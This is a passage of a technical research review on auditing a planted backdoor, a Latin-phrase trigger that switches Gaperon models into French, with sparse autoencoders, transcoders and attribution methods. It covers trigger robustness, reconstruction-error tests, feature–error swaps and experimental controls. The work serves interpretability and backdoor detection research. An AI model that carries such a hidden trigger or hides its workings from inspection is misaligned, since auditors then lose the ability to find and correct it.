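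A clean prompt is the natural baseline for behaviour but a poor one for reconstruction error, because the triggered prompt has nine extra tokens of strange Latin that a dictionary may reconstruct badly whether or not they trigger anything.

Reordering the trigger's three words isn't enough to disable it. Four of the five possible reorderings still worked at least 96 percent of the time, and the fifth, a complete reversal, worked 70 percent of the time. Kulumba and colleagues therefore scrambled the trigger by shuffling its nine tokens across word boundaries. Twelve percent of the scrambled prompts still favoured French, compared with 98 percent of the triggered ones. A tester should identify the scrambled prompts that favour French and report the results with and without them.

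Scrambled tokens may produce large errors simply because they no longer form words. A harmless Latin phrase avoids that problem. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* used ten fake triggers for each language, matched to the real trigger in total length and tokens per word. Averaging over several phrases reduces the influence of any one phrase's peculiarities.

These phrases look like the trigger, but the model saw the real trigger 25,600 times in training and probably never saw most of the fakes. The German trigger is a useful addition because the developers planted it equally often and it doesn't produce French. It isn't neutral, though, because Antoun and colleagues found SAE features that detected both triggers in 13 of the 27 layers of the 8B model where they could compare the two.

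As a control, Antoun and colleagues used ordinary instructions to translate a text from English into French or German. If the error vectors on these prompts resemble those on triggered prompts, the dictionary probably has trouble with French output in general rather than with the backdoor. The comparison of errors should use the last token of each prompt, because SAEs reconstruct tokens near the start of a text more easily and mixing positions would distort the result. Antoun and colleagues compared the last trigger token with every token of the translation prompts, which is reasonable when looking for features specific to the trigger.

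Random noise is a poor substitute for these controls. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend replacing the key tokens with similar ones instead. When they traced how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, the peak effect of MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement. They suspect noise puts the model into states it doesn't normally enter.

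Kulumba and colleagues had the same problem. When they replaced the trigger with noise, the model produced degenerate text in six of the ten cases they inspected. When they used common English words instead, their figure for the last MLP changed by only about three percentage points, but recovery at layer 3 rose from 1 to 47 percent. Their results are therefore more reliable for late layers than for early ones. Noise is even less suitable for testing a dictionary, which is trained on ordinary activations and would probably reconstruct noisy ones badly regardless of the trigger's effect.

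### Dictionaries

The most informative design is to train several dictionaries that differ only in how often the trigger appears in their training data. Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on the ordinary Gaperon mixture, a version enriched with triggered text, and a version with no triggers. If an example is 1,024 tokens long, an SAE's training data included about 800 triggered examples with the ordinary mixture and about 39,000 with the enriched one. By the same calculation, triggered examples were roughly ten times as frequent in the ordinary mixture as in pretraining as a whole, so even that mixture makes the trigger easier to learn than a representative sample would.

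The trigger-free condition comes closest to the position of an auditor who doesn't know the trigger, and Antoun and colleagues present it as an approximation of a blind audit. Although the dictionary was trained without the trigger, the team used triggered prompts to decide which features to examine. The results therefore show which features such a dictionary contains, but not whether an auditor would find them.

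For the 8B model, the team tried JumpReLU SAEs with about 33,000 or 131,000 features and a target L0 of 1 or 5, and their main tables give the best result from each group of runs. Choosing the best run requires the trigger, which a blind auditor wouldn't have. A tester who wants to imitate a blind auditor should choose the number of features and L0 by how well the dictionary reconstructs ordinary text, then keep them fixed. With an L0 of 1, the dictionary describes each activation with one feature on average, so large errors are likely on any text. Testing several L0 values would show whether a high error share comes from the trigger or from using a very sparse dictionary.

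The team trained SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of MLPs and attention. The MLP SAEs are not transcoders, because they reconstruct an MLP's output from that same output. Testing circuit tracing itself would require training a CLT or a full set of transcoders for Gaperon-8B. If there were only enough computing power for some layers, layer 31 and the first few would be the priorities.

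A tester also has to choose whether to train the dictionary on the backdoored model or on the clean model it was made from. Antoun and colleagues trained all their SAEs on the backdoored models. Gaperon has no clean counterpart, so a tester would have to fine-tune a backdoor into another model that already has public transcoders. Comparing those transcoders with new ones trained on the backdoored model would show how much of the error share comes from using a dictionary trained before the backdoor was added.

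### Measuring the switch

The success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the backdoor's behaviour. Antoun and colleagues let the model write up to 64 tokens and used an automatic classifier to identify the language. The success rate measures what an auditor cares about most, but it can miss large changes. In Gaperon-8B, the median logit difference was +5.5 on triggered prompts and −0.5 on scrambled ones. If a reconstruction removed half of that gap, the typical triggered prompt would still have a difference of +2.5 and would probably still continue in French. The success rate might hardly change, even though the reconstruction error carried half the effect.

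Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures for this reason, and trust the logit difference most when measures give conflicting results. The logit difference also suits attribution graphs because, once normalisation is fixed, it is a linear function of the final residual stream, so the contributions of features and errors add up. Probabilities lack this property, because the same change in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

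Percentages also depend on the control. When Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger with common English words, the median logit difference was about −2.4. A loss of 3 logits is about 38 percent of the trigger's effect measured against that control, but 50 percent measured against the scrambled prompts. A tester should therefore report the raw logits along with any percentage, and choose the French and English tokens before running the test.

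An intervention that damages the model can flatten all its predictions, which pulls the logit difference towards zero. This looks like removing the backdoor on a triggered prompt, or partly restoring it on a control that favours English. Checking the French and English averages separately and reading some of the generated text both help to detect this problem. If the French average falls and the English average doesn't rise, or the text turns to nonsense, the intervention has probably broken the model, and the change in logit difference can't count as evidence about the trigger.

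## Running the model on reconstructions alone

The most direct way to test whether a backdoor depends on the reconstruction error is to discard the error. The tester runs the model on a triggered prompt, replaces an activation $x$ with its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and computes the later layers from $\hat{x}$. If the model still switches to French, the features at that point are enough to activate the backdoor. If it doesn't, either the error contained something the backdoor depends on, or the replacement damaged the model more generally. Most of the difficulty is in telling these two causes apart.

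For a single SAE, the tester makes four runs: a triggered prompt and its control, each with and without the replacement. With $LD$ for the logit difference between French and English, the fraction of the trigger's effect that survives is

$$R=\frac{LD_{\text{triggered}}(\hat{x})-LD_{\text{control}}(\hat{x})}{LD_{\text{triggered}}(x)-LD_{\text{control}}(x)}.$$

The model also needs to be run on reconstructions of the control prompts, because an SAE may push it towards English on any prompt. Gaperon-8B's median logit difference is +5.5 on triggered prompts and −0.5 on scrambled ones. If a reconstruction lowered both medians by 6, the typical triggered prompt would favour English and the success rate would fall sharply, but the gap between the medians would still be 6 logits and $R$ would still be 1.

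The tester also has to choose which tokens to reconstruct. Antoun and colleagues inserted their SAEs while the model was generating text and don't mention limiting them to particular tokens, so the SAE presumably reconstructed the trigger, the English prompt and up to 64 generated tokens. A model could then fail to write French because the SAE reconstructs French text badly, even if it reconstructs the trigger well. Reconstructing only the last position of the prompt, which carries the French trigger's signal from about layer 8 onwards, would do less damage and give a clearer result.

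Even when reconstruction scores are good, the test is still necessary. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a research log, argues that an SAE can score better on explained variance in larger models simply because their activations vary more, even while it preserves the model's behaviour less well. Some behavioural scores also overstate how well an SAE preserves behaviour. A common one compares using the reconstruction with deleting the activation. If the model's loss is 2 normally, 13 after deletion and 3 with the reconstruction, the SAE "recovers" 10 of the 11 lost points, or 91 percent. But a rise of 1 in the loss means the model typically gives the correct next token only 37 percent of its former probability.

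### Replacing every MLP at once

Circuit tracing replaces the MLP outputs at every layer, so its version of the test is to run the whole replacement model without adding any errors back. Let $\delta^\ell$ be the difference between the residual stream entering layer $\ell$ in this run and in the original run. It starts at zero, and each layer changes it:

$$\delta^{\ell+1}=\delta^{\ell}+\Delta^{\ell}_{\text{attention}}+\Delta^{\ell}_{\text{features}}-e^{\ell}.$$

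Here $e^\ell$ is the reconstruction error from the original run. The two $\Delta$ terms are the changes that the altered stream causes in the attention output and in the transcoder's prediction. After layer 1 the difference is just $-e^1$. At layer 2, that difference produces the $\Delta$ terms, and $-e^2$ is added. The same happens at each later layer, with that layer's own error.

A backdoor can fail at layer 31 because of reconstruction errors in layers that have no part in it. To find where the backdoor is lost, a tester can replace each layer on its own, then replace groups of layers, starting with the last and working backwards. If the backdoor survives each single replacement but not all of them together, the cause could be accumulated error or a signal that several layers carry redundantly.

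The reconstruction errors must also be left out completely. A local replacement model includes them, so its output always matches the original's, and a tester who sees it switch to French learns nothing about the features. The same is true of the version for image generators in *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026).

Published fidelity figures need the same check. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used transcoders for four Qwen-3 models on prompts about storing and retrieving facts about a user. On 150 prompts per model, the replacement and the original had the same most likely next token 97.3 to 98.7 percent of the time. The average KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, was at most 0.0026. Ameisen and colleagues' uncorrected replacement agreed with its original on only 50 percent of prompts.

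Part of that gap must come from the prompts. Mao and colleagues' prompts end partway through a fixed output format, where few continuations are plausible, whereas Ameisen and colleagues left out the prompts on which the model was most confident. But Mao and colleagues don't say whether they removed the errors for this comparison, and the local replacement model they describe elsewhere includes them. With errors included, the match should be perfect apart from rounding. The reported rates correspond to two to four mismatches in 150, which rounding in their 16-bit format could perhaps produce. Even if they did remove the errors, high agreement on these prompts would not show that a trigger survives, because the tester has to measure that on triggered prompts.

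### Detecting and controlling the Gaperon triggers

The best available evidence about the single-SAE test is a by-product of work by Antoun and colleagues, who set out to learn whether the features that detect a trigger also control it. To measure detection, they recorded which features fired at the last token of 5,000 triggered prompts and compared this with firing on 10,000 translation examples and 100,000 passages from the pretraining mixture.

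They measured how well features control the language switch, using 100 English prompts of 32 tokens each. In *steering*, they added a feature's decoder direction to the activations of a clean prompt and counted how often the model switched language. In *ablation*, they ran the model on triggered prompts with the SAE inserted, zeroed up to ten of the best detectors, and counted how often the switch disappeared.

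Including more triggered text in the SAE's training data improved detection. At layer 26, it raised the best F1 score from 0.30 to 0.87 for French and from 0.27 to 0.74 for German. At layer 15, it raised the best scores from about 0.95 to 1.0.

Features that were good detectors were often useless for control. In the enriched layer-15 runs, SAEs on attention and MLP outputs had perfect detectors for both languages, but steering with their features produced the target language at most 2 percent of the time, and ablating them lowered the switching rate by at most 4 percentage points. Residual-stream features gave much more control. Steering with one produced French 89 percent of the time, and ablation in the same SAE almost eliminated the French switch. Ablation lowered the German switching rate from 92 percent to zero, though no feature in that group of runs could induce German.

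The 1B model's results show that a poor detector can also give good control. At layer 12, the best F1 for German was 0.25, but ablation lowered German continuations by 86 points. At layer 8, the best F1 was 0.85, but ablation lowered German continuations by at most 4 points. With residual-stream SAEs trained at every layer of that model, ablation lowered French continuations most in layers 2 to 8, by 80 points or more.

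The team also tried Matryoshka SAEs, a different architecture that nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. In the 8B model, these often detected triggers as well as the main SAEs did but never induced a language more than 5 percent of the time. Their only strong ablation result was a 90-point drop for German in the enriched layer-15 runs.

Features near the output seem to reflect a language choice already made in earlier layers. A gradient-based estimate ranked three features of a layer-31 residual-stream SAE among the largest contributors to French output on most prompts. Removing all three raised the French rate from 71 to 77 percent, so they did not control the switch to French. The estimate was computed with the reconstruction error added back, so it compares features with one another but does not measure the error's contribution.

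### Where reconstruction alone stopped the switch

Ablation requires inserting the SAE, so the team also measured the switching rate with the SAE inserted and no features removed, which is the reconstruction-only test. The results below are for the residual stream at layer 15, with SAEs trained on the enriched mixture.

| Features in the SAE | Sparsity label | French after reconstruction | German after reconstruction |
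|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | L0 = 1 | 82% | 92% |
| 131,072 | L0 = 1 | 89% | 92% |
| 32,768 | L0 = 5 | 0% | 11% |
| 131,072 | L0 = 5 | 0% | 33% |

All four SAEs had a near-perfect detector for each trigger, with F1 scores of 1.0 in the L0 = 5 runs. So in those two SAEs a feature fired reliably on the trigger, but the reconstruction no longer made the model write French. Sampling noise cannot explain the difference between the rows, because with 100 prompts an observed rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of at most about 4 percent. But each row comes from a single trained SAE, and another training run might behave differently.

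The same thing happened with SAEs trained without triggers. The layer-15 residual SAEs that were best at steering clean prompts into French and German reduced the triggered rates to 16 percent for French and 0 percent for German. But some trigger-free SAEs at layer 26 kept French at 75 percent and German at 92 percent, and ablation then lowered both to 39 percent.

Steering at layer 15 adds a feature's direction to the original activation and leaves the rest in place, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The steering result therefore doesn't show that the model can write French, or anything else, from the reconstruction alone, so it doesn't prove that the model worked properly with those trigger-free SAEs and had lost only the trigger.

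Antoun and colleagues treat an ablation result as valid only if at least 50 percent of triggered prompts still switch after reconstruction. This is sensible for their purpose, since they can't measure how well removing a feature stops a switch that reconstruction has already stopped. But it excludes the cases in which the reconstruction error might contain something the backdoor needs. Their plot of ablation results by layer omits these cases, so it doesn't show how far the switching rate fell in each. A study of reconstruction error should report the rate after reconstruction for every SAE, along with examples of what the model wrote.

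### Why MLP and attention SAEs preserved the switch

In the same enriched layer-15 experiments, the switch survived 91 to 100 percent of the time when a single attention or MLP output was replaced with its SAE reconstruction. This is weak evidence that those SAEs captured the trigger, because the switch would almost certainly have survived even if they had not.

By layer 15, the residual stream already carries the French trigger's signal, and replacing only the output of that layer's attention or MLP leaves that signal unchanged. Kulumba and colleagues found no helpful MLP in the middle layers, so the switch might have survived there even with an SAE that reconstructed nothing useful.

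A tester can check whether the switch needs a layer's MLP by replacing the MLP's output with its average over ordinary text, which removes everything specific to the prompt. If the switch still works, it doesn't need that MLP, and the fact that it also works with the SAE's reconstruction is not evidence about the SAE's features. Antoun and colleagues trained their MLP SAEs for the 8B model at layers 15 and 26 but not at layer 31, where the reconstruction test would be most informative because the MLP there converts the trigger's signal into French.

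### A missing signal or a damaged model

The strength of the evidence from the layer-15 failures depends partly on how sparse the SAEs were, and the sparsity labels are misleading. Antoun and colleagues describe L0 = 1 and L0 = 5 as sparsity targets. If these numbers counted active features, the SAEs would be far sparser than Anthropic's CLTs, and general damage would be the obvious explanation for the failures.

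The labels are more likely to be penalty strengths. The team trained its SAEs with the SAELens library, whose guide, Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, contains a recipe with the same threshold, bandwidth and normalisation settings the team reports. In that recipe, 5.0 is the coefficient of the sparsity penalty. The page for the released SAEs, almanach's *Gaperon Scope*, also lists "l0_1.0" among the training hyperparameters. The coefficient corresponds to $\lambda$ in the JumpReLU loss that Anthropic published in the Transformer Circuits Thread.

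On this reading, the L0 = 5 SAEs had five times the penalty for each active feature and so used fewer features than the L0 = 1 SAEs. An SAE labeled L0 = 1 may use more than one feature to describe an activation. The label alone doesn't show that the SAEs were unusually sparse, so a tester should check the measured number of active features, which the team plots in an appendix, before comparing these SAEs with those used for circuit tracing.

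The penalty could explain the pattern in the table. Raising $\lambda$ removes features that each explain only a little of the activation, so the reconstruction could lose part of the trigger's signal even though a strong detector remains. But a higher penalty also makes the reconstruction of everything else worse, so the same pattern would appear if the SAE had simply damaged the model.

One Matryoshka SAE result suggests that a trigger can survive moderate sparsity. These SAEs fix the average number of active features at 10 or 100. Ablation in one of them lowered German continuations by 90 percentage points, so the switching rate after reconstruction must have been at least 90 percent. Antoun and colleagues' summary tables don't give the activation site for that run, but it was almost certainly the residual stream, where ablation usually worked.

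General damage also doesn't easily explain the difference between the two languages. With the wider L0 = 5 SAE, a third of the German-triggered prompts still switched, but none of the French-triggered ones did. Gaperon was trained on much less German than French, so general damage should impair its German at least as much as its French. The result might still be an artefact if the language classifier mistook broken text for German.

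The team's list of detectors suggests a more specific explanation. In each L0 = 5 residual SAE, a single feature detects both the French and the German trigger with an F1 of 1.0, and no other feature scores above 0.5 for either. The F1 score doesn't penalise a feature for detecting both triggers, because the comparison text contained neither. Each L0 = 1 SAE also has a feature that detects both triggers, but it has a second feature that detects one of them.

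Perhaps the more heavily penalised SAEs preserved the information that a trigger was present but lost which language it targeted. The difference between the French and German signals would then be in the reconstruction error. This is only an inference from two SAEs, and they may instead have kept the language information in lower-scoring features or in how strongly the shared feature fires for each trigger. The idea would be easy to check by counting German continuations on French-triggered prompts and French ones on German-triggered prompts, but for these runs the team reports only how often the model produced the trigger's own target language.

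Counting every language would also help with runs that pass the 50 percent rule. In the wider L0 = 1 SAE, ablation reduced the share of continuations in French to 28 percent, but only 47 percent were in English. The classifier labelled the remaining quarter as neither, so the ablation did something other than restore the model's normal behaviour.

### How harmful ordinary reconstruction errors are

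The errors of SAEs do more harm than their size suggests, so a comparison with random noise may be a poor test for general damage. In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Wes Gurnee (2024) replaced activations in GPT-2 small either with an SAE's reconstruction or with a random point at the same distance from the original. In the residual stream, the reconstruction changed the model's next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, measured by KL divergence. The gap remained when he replaced a single token, and SAEs' tendency to shrink activations didn't explain it. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7.

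On many tokens, the reconstruction did about as much harm as random noise, but on some it did far more. A large effect on one trigger phrase in a backdoor test may therefore come from a token with an unusually harmful reconstruction, rather than from a backdoor.

The gap probably arises because random noise mostly misses the directions that later layers respond to, whereas reconstruction error, which consists partly of missing features, is concentrated in those directions. So if a switch to French survives random noise but fails under reconstruction, the tester has not learned anything specific to the backdoor, because ordinary predictions show the same pattern.

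Some of the harm occurs because the SAE incorrectly decodes information that its features still contain. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, repeated the comparison on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B and found a ratio of about 3. Adding a small network that predicts the SAE's error from its active features reduced the ratio to 2.1. The network's only input is the features, so it can't restore information they have lost and must be correcting mistakes in how the SAE turns them back into an activation. Training the SAE and the network together roughly halved the KL divergence caused by the reconstruction.

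A backdoor trigger can fail under reconstruction even when the features contain everything needed to identify it. A tester could check for this by applying Claflin's approach to the L0 = 5 SAEs, predicting the error from the features and adding the prediction to the reconstruction. If the French switch returned, the fault would lie in the decoder. If it didn't, there would be somewhat more reason to think the features lack the signal, though a better predictor might still restore the switch.

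Ordinary behaviour can depend just as heavily on reconstruction errors. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* studied how Gemma-2 2B makes verbs agree with their subjects across an intervening clause. Removing the residual-stream errors from the circuit destroyed the model's performance, but restoring a small group of features in the later middle layers fully recovered it. The post suggests that the errors contain intermediate steps in computing what those later features represent.

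The results of that experiment resemble those from Gaperon, where trigger-free SAEs lost the switch at layer 15 but in some cases kept it at layer 26. They also show that a failure on triggered prompts is not by itself a sign of concealment, since nobody planted subject–verb agreement as a backdoor.

### The missing controls

Antoun and colleagues tested reconstruction on triggered prompts but used neither a noise control nor an ordinary French control. To interpret the failures they found at layer 15, a tester would need to repeat the reconstructions with both controls, using the same SAEs and replacing the same tokens.

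To test whether noise of the same size as the SAE's error stops the trigger from working, the tester replaces $x$ with $x+\|e\|u$, where $u$ is a random direction of length one and $\|e\|$ is the length of the error on that token. Each prompt needs several random draws because individual directions can differ. If the noise alone stops the trigger, the trigger is fragile and its failure under the SAE needs no further explanation. Random noise disrupts the model less than a typical SAE error, so the tester should also replace $x$ with $x-e'$, where $e'$ is the error from an unrelated prompt, rescaled to the same length. The error is subtracted because the SAE's reconstruction is $x-e$. This gives the perturbation a realistic direction without removing anything specific to the trigger.

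The tester gives the model an ordinary French passage and checks whether it continues in French from the reconstruction. If it can't, the SAE has impaired the model's ability to write French, and the backdoor could not have worked even if the reconstruction preserved its signal.

*Translation.* A request to translate English into French is a closer match, because it also gives the model a reason in the prompt to switch from English to French. The French rate must be high without the SAE, or it has little room to fall. This is a particular concern for German. Antoun and colleagues already had suitable translation prompts, but used them only to find features.

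As with any intervention, the tester should also read some of the continuations and record how much the model's loss rises on ordinary English text.

Suppose the reconstruction lowers the French rate from 98 to 5 percent on triggered prompts but only from 95 to 90 percent on translation prompts, and that neither random noise nor errors from unrelated prompts stop the switch to French. General damage would then be an unlikely explanation, and the tester could conclude that this SAE's error contains something the trigger depends on. If the French rate on translation prompts also fell to 10 percent, the tester would learn almost nothing about the backdoor. No published Gaperon experiment yet distinguishes these two cases.

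### What each outcome allows a tester to conclude

If the backdoor fails when the model runs on reconstructions alone, even a well-controlled test doesn't measure the error's share of the trigger signal, because discarding the error also changes how later layers respond to the remaining features. Measuring that share requires swapping features and errors separately between triggered and control runs. If the backdoor still works, the error may also carry the signal, since the features and the error may each contain enough of it to trigger the behavior.

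| Result on reconstructions alone | Result of the controls | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Switch survives a residual-stream SAE | None needed | The trigger doesn't need the error at this layer, though the error may also carry its signal |
| Switch survives a single MLP or attention SAE | It also survives when the output is replaced by its average | None about the features |
| Switch survives a single MLP or attention SAE | It fails when the output is replaced by its average | The features capture enough of what this component contributes |
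| Switch survives a full replacement model | The tester has confirmed that no errors were added back | The trigger doesn't need the MLP errors, but may act through attention |
| Switch fails | Ordinary French or translation fails too | The dictionary damages the model, so the test is uninformative |
| Switch fails | French and translation survive, but errors from unrelated prompts also stop the switch | The trigger is sensitive to ordinary reconstruction errors |
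| Switch fails | French and translation survive, and neither kind of noise stops the switch | The discarded error contains something the trigger needs |
| Model switches to the wrong language | French and translation survive | The reconstruction preserves the presence of a trigger but not its target |

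## Swapping features and errors between triggered and clean runs

A tester can measure how much of a trigger's effect the error carries by copying either the features or the error from the triggered run into the control run, leaving the other unchanged, and seeing how far the output moves towards French. Because the error always comes from a real run, this test does less general damage to the model than running it on the reconstruction alone.

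For an SAE on the residual stream, the procedure is as follows, with $t$ for the triggered prompt and $c$ for the control:

1. Choose a triggered prompt and a control with the same number of tokens. Run the model on both and record the activation at the chosen layer and last position.
2. Use the SAE to split each activation into a reconstruction and an error, $x_t=\hat{x}_t+e_t$ and $x_c=\hat{x}_c+e_c$.
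3. Run the control prompt four more times, replacing the activation with $\hat{x}_c+e_c$, $\hat{x}_t+e_c$, $\hat{x}_c+e_t$ and $\hat{x}_t+e_t$ in turn. Let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Record the logit difference between French and English each time.

The run with $\hat{x}_c+e_c$ should match the ordinary control run exactly, so it mainly checks the code. The other three give the feature effect $F$, the error effect $E$ and the interaction $I$:

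$$F=LD(\hat{x}_t,e_c)-LD(\hat{x}_c,e_c),\qquad E=LD(\hat{x}_c,e_t)-LD(\hat{x}_c,e_c),$$

$$I=LD(\hat{x}_t,e_t)-LD(\hat{x}_c,e_c)-F-E.$$

Suppose the four runs give these logit differences (the numbers are invented):

| | Control error | Triggered error |
|---|---|---|
| Control features | −4 | +2 |
| Triggered features | −1 | +6 |

Suppose also that the ordinary triggered run gives +6. Inserting both parts gives the same value, so the swapped activation accounts for the trigger's whole effect of 10 logits. The feature effect is 3, the error effect is 6, and the interaction is 1.

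Swapping the error first adds 6 of the 10 logits, so the error's share is 60 percent. Swapping the features first raises the logit difference to −1, and the error then adds the remaining 7, so its share is 70 percent. The shares differ because the features and the error interact in later layers, which are nonlinear. For example, a neuron might fire only when the two together push it over its threshold. There is therefore no correct way to assign the extra logit to one or the other.

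A tester should report both figures, because their average can hide how the backdoor works. If neither the features nor the error has any effect alone, but together they produce the full switch, the error's share is 0 percent when it is swapped first and 100 percent when it is swapped second. If either one alone produces the full switch, the shares are 100 and 0 percent. The average is 50 percent in both cases, but removing the error would stop the backdoor only in the first case.

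Inserting both parts may also give a lower result than the triggered run. If it gave +3 instead of +6, only 7 of the 10 logits would pass through this position and layer, and the other 3 would reach the output from other tokens. The denominator of the error share should still be 10, because the share is a fraction of the whole effect. A tester cannot add up shares from different layers of the residual stream, because 60 percent at layer 15 and 70 percent at layer 16 would mostly measure the same signal twice.

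With a transcoder, the tester swaps the two parts of an MLP's output instead. The last MLP in Gaperon-8B, in layer 31, is the obvious place to start. Only the final normalisation and a linear map follow it, so the interaction should be small and the two shares nearly equal. The tester can also insert the triggered errors at every layer of the control run, once with the transcoder features allowed to change and once with them fixed at their control values. The difference between the two results is the part of the errors' effect that passes through later features.

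No published study of Gaperon has run any version of this test. The closest evidence comes from work on ordinary grammar.

### Errors as parts of a circuit

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) represents Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model, as a graph of SAE features and SAE errors. The SAEs cover the residual stream and the attention and MLP outputs, and their errors make up 1 to 15 percent of the activations' variance. Unlike the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, this graph can have edges leading into an error, so a reader can see which earlier nodes affected it.

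They scored each node by its *indirect effect*, which is how much the output changes when the node takes its value from a different prompt:

$$\text{IE}(a)=m\big(x_{\text{clean}}\mid \text{do}(a=a_{\text{patch}})\big)-m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

Here $m$ is a measure of the output, and "do" means setting the node's value directly. One pair of prompts was "The teacher" and "The teachers", and $m$ was the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". If the node is an error, the indirect effect equals $E$ in the swap test.

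To test whether a circuit explained the behaviour, Marks and colleagues replaced every node outside it with its average value over the dataset. They scored the remaining performance, which they called faithfulness, on a scale from 0 (every node averaged) to 1 (the full model). Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on subject–verb agreement, whereas circuits of individual neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half.

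Those small circuits relied on their error nodes. The team found that removing the residual-stream errors "severely disrupts the model", while removing attention and MLP errors did less harm. *RelP* (2025), which proposes a different way of estimating nodes' effects, reports the same pattern. Similarly, only residual-stream reconstructions stopped the switch at layer 15 in Gaperon.

Marks and colleagues also noticed that errors accounted for a smaller proportion of the total effect in circuits built with better SAEs, and suggested using that proportion to judge SAEs. The proportion of a trigger's effect that passes through the error therefore depends on the SAE as much as on the backdoor. A figure such as 60 percent is hard to interpret without the SAE's name, size and sparsity.

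### Relays and missing steps

An error with a large effect may only carry a signal that the dictionary represents again a few layers later. The graph then has a gap in the middle but still leads to features people can name. It is worse for an auditor when no later feature represents what the error contributes, because the graph is then missing a step that the output depends on.

To tell these apart, the tester inserts the triggered error into the control run and notes which later features move towards their triggered values. The tester then goes back to the triggered prompt, replaces the error with the control's, and resets those later features to their triggered values. Errors in the layers between should also stay at their control values, because the signal could otherwise pass through them.

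In the worked example, combining the triggered features with the control error gave a logit difference of −1, a loss of 7 logits. If restoring the later features raises the difference to +5, those features account for 6 of the 7 lost logits. If the difference stays near −1, something is missing from the later features too.

Even if restoring the features brings the behaviour back, the error may also affect the output by another route. To check for one, the tester can run a blocking test, which inserts the triggered error into the control run but holds the later features at their control values. In the example, inserting the error without holding those features gave a logit difference of +2. If holding them brings the difference back to about −4, the error had no other important route. If the difference stays near +2, it had one.

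Neither test shows where the signal in the error came from. To find out, the tester can insert triggered features from an earlier layer into the control run and check whether the later error moves towards its triggered value. If it does, the earlier features already contained the signal, and the dictionary failed to capture it for a few layers.

The Gemma-2 2B experiment from the last section, in which restoring features repaired subject–verb agreement, is one such restoration. The project, part of a part-time research programme called AI Safety Camp, used incomplete sentences like "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb has to agree with "girls" rather than "assistants". At the last token, the residual-stream error in layer 17 strongly influenced a feature for plural subjects in layer 18. After layer 18, the errors' estimated importance dropped sharply. The team guessed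 that the errors mattered only for computing that feature.

Replacing the residual errors at the last token with their averages in all but the final two layers reduced faithfulness to 0.13. Restoring the plural-subject feature alone did nothing, so the original guess was wrong. But restoring 25 features in layer 18 raised faithfulness to about 0.6, and including features from layer 19 raised it to between 0.8 and 0.9. Restoring as few as three features from layers 16 to 21 was enough for a complete repair.

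The results for layers 18 and 19 are more informative, because by layer 21 the features may already represent the choice between a singular and a plural verb. In that case, restoring them would repair the sentence whatever had gone wrong earlier. The final layer's error was also an exception to the pattern, because restoring features did not make up for its loss, whichever range of layers was restored.

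The team's preferred explanation is *cross-layer superposition*, an idea from Anthropic. A model may spread the computation of one feature over several layers, so each layer holds only a partial result. An SAE trained on one of these layers might have no feature for the partial result and leave it in the error, while an SAE at a later layer might capture the finished feature. In that case, a wider SAE at the same layer might not help much.

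This is still a hypothesis. The errors could equally contain ordinary features that the SAEs failed to learn, or an older, redundant mechanism for the same task. The team tried to test its explanation with crosscoders, dictionaries that read several layers at once, but too many of the crosscoders' features never fired. They describe their results as preliminary and partial. They were also puzzled that the restored features worked better when the errors were set to zero than when they were averaged, since zeroing should disturb the model more.

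The project also found a statistical problem that applies to error shares. Faithfulness is a ratio, and its denominator was close to zero on sentences where the model had little preference between the verbs, so the ratio took extreme values. When the team kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 sentences on which the model clearly favoured the right verb, the average faithfulness of one circuit of about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half the sentences and failed almost completely on the rest.

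Gaperon has the same problem because some scrambled triggers still make the model favour French, so the effect in the denominator is almost zero. A tester should average the logit differences over all pairs before dividing, and plot the individual pairs.

A similar experiment on Gaperon could start from the SAEs trained without triggers, some of which lost the switch at layer 15 but kept it at layer 26. The tester would replace the layer-15 error on triggered prompts and restore features in later layers. Layer 26 would be a poor choice because features close to the output could make the model produce French regardless of the trigger.

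### Estimating the swap from gradients

An exact swap needs a separate run for every node. A 32-token prompt with a nine-token trigger has 1,312 residual-stream errors in a 32-layer model, and far more active features. *Attribution patching* estimates all their effects from one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which computes how sensitive the output is to small changes in each node. For an error, the estimate is

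$$\hat{E}=\nabla_x m\,\big|_{c}\cdot(e_t-e_c).$$

The vector $\nabla_x m$ is the gradient of the output measure with respect to the activation, calculated on the control run. Because $x=\hat{x}+e$, the gradient with respect to the error is the same vector. The feature estimate is $\nabla_x m\cdot(\hat{x}_t-\hat{x}_c)$. Because the method treats the rest of the model as linear, the feature and error estimates add up to the estimate for the whole activation, with no interaction term.

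A tester can roughly estimate the interaction by also calculating the gradient on the triggered run. The control gradient estimates the effect of adding the error (6 in the example), and the triggered gradient estimates the effect of removing it (7). A large gap between the two estimates means the later layers are far from linear, so the tester should run exact swaps.

The approximation fails when the output responds abruptly. If a later neuron stays inactive until the trigger's signal passes a threshold, a small change to the control activation doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero even though the full swap would produce French. Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching's estimates were close to the exact effects for most features and errors, but too low in the first MLP and the early layers of the residual stream. Integrated gradients, which they computed by averaging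 gradients at ten points between the two activations, worked much better in those layers.

This matters for Gaperon, where early attention heads combine nine tokens into one signal. If the model responds only to the full phrase, slightly changing one token's activation may have little effect. In the middle layers, attribution patching is probably good enough to choose which errors to swap. The AI Safety Camp team found that its results correlated almost perfectly with those of exact patching for the residual errors at the two token positions they checked.

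Some gradient methods leave out the error altogether. Antoun and colleagues scored each feature by its activation times the gradient, $A_j=h_j\,\partial M/\partial h_j$, where $M$ is the summed logits of some French tokens minus those of some English ones. They detached the error that they added back, which means that the software treats it as a constant. If the later layers were linear with weights $w$, the output measure would be

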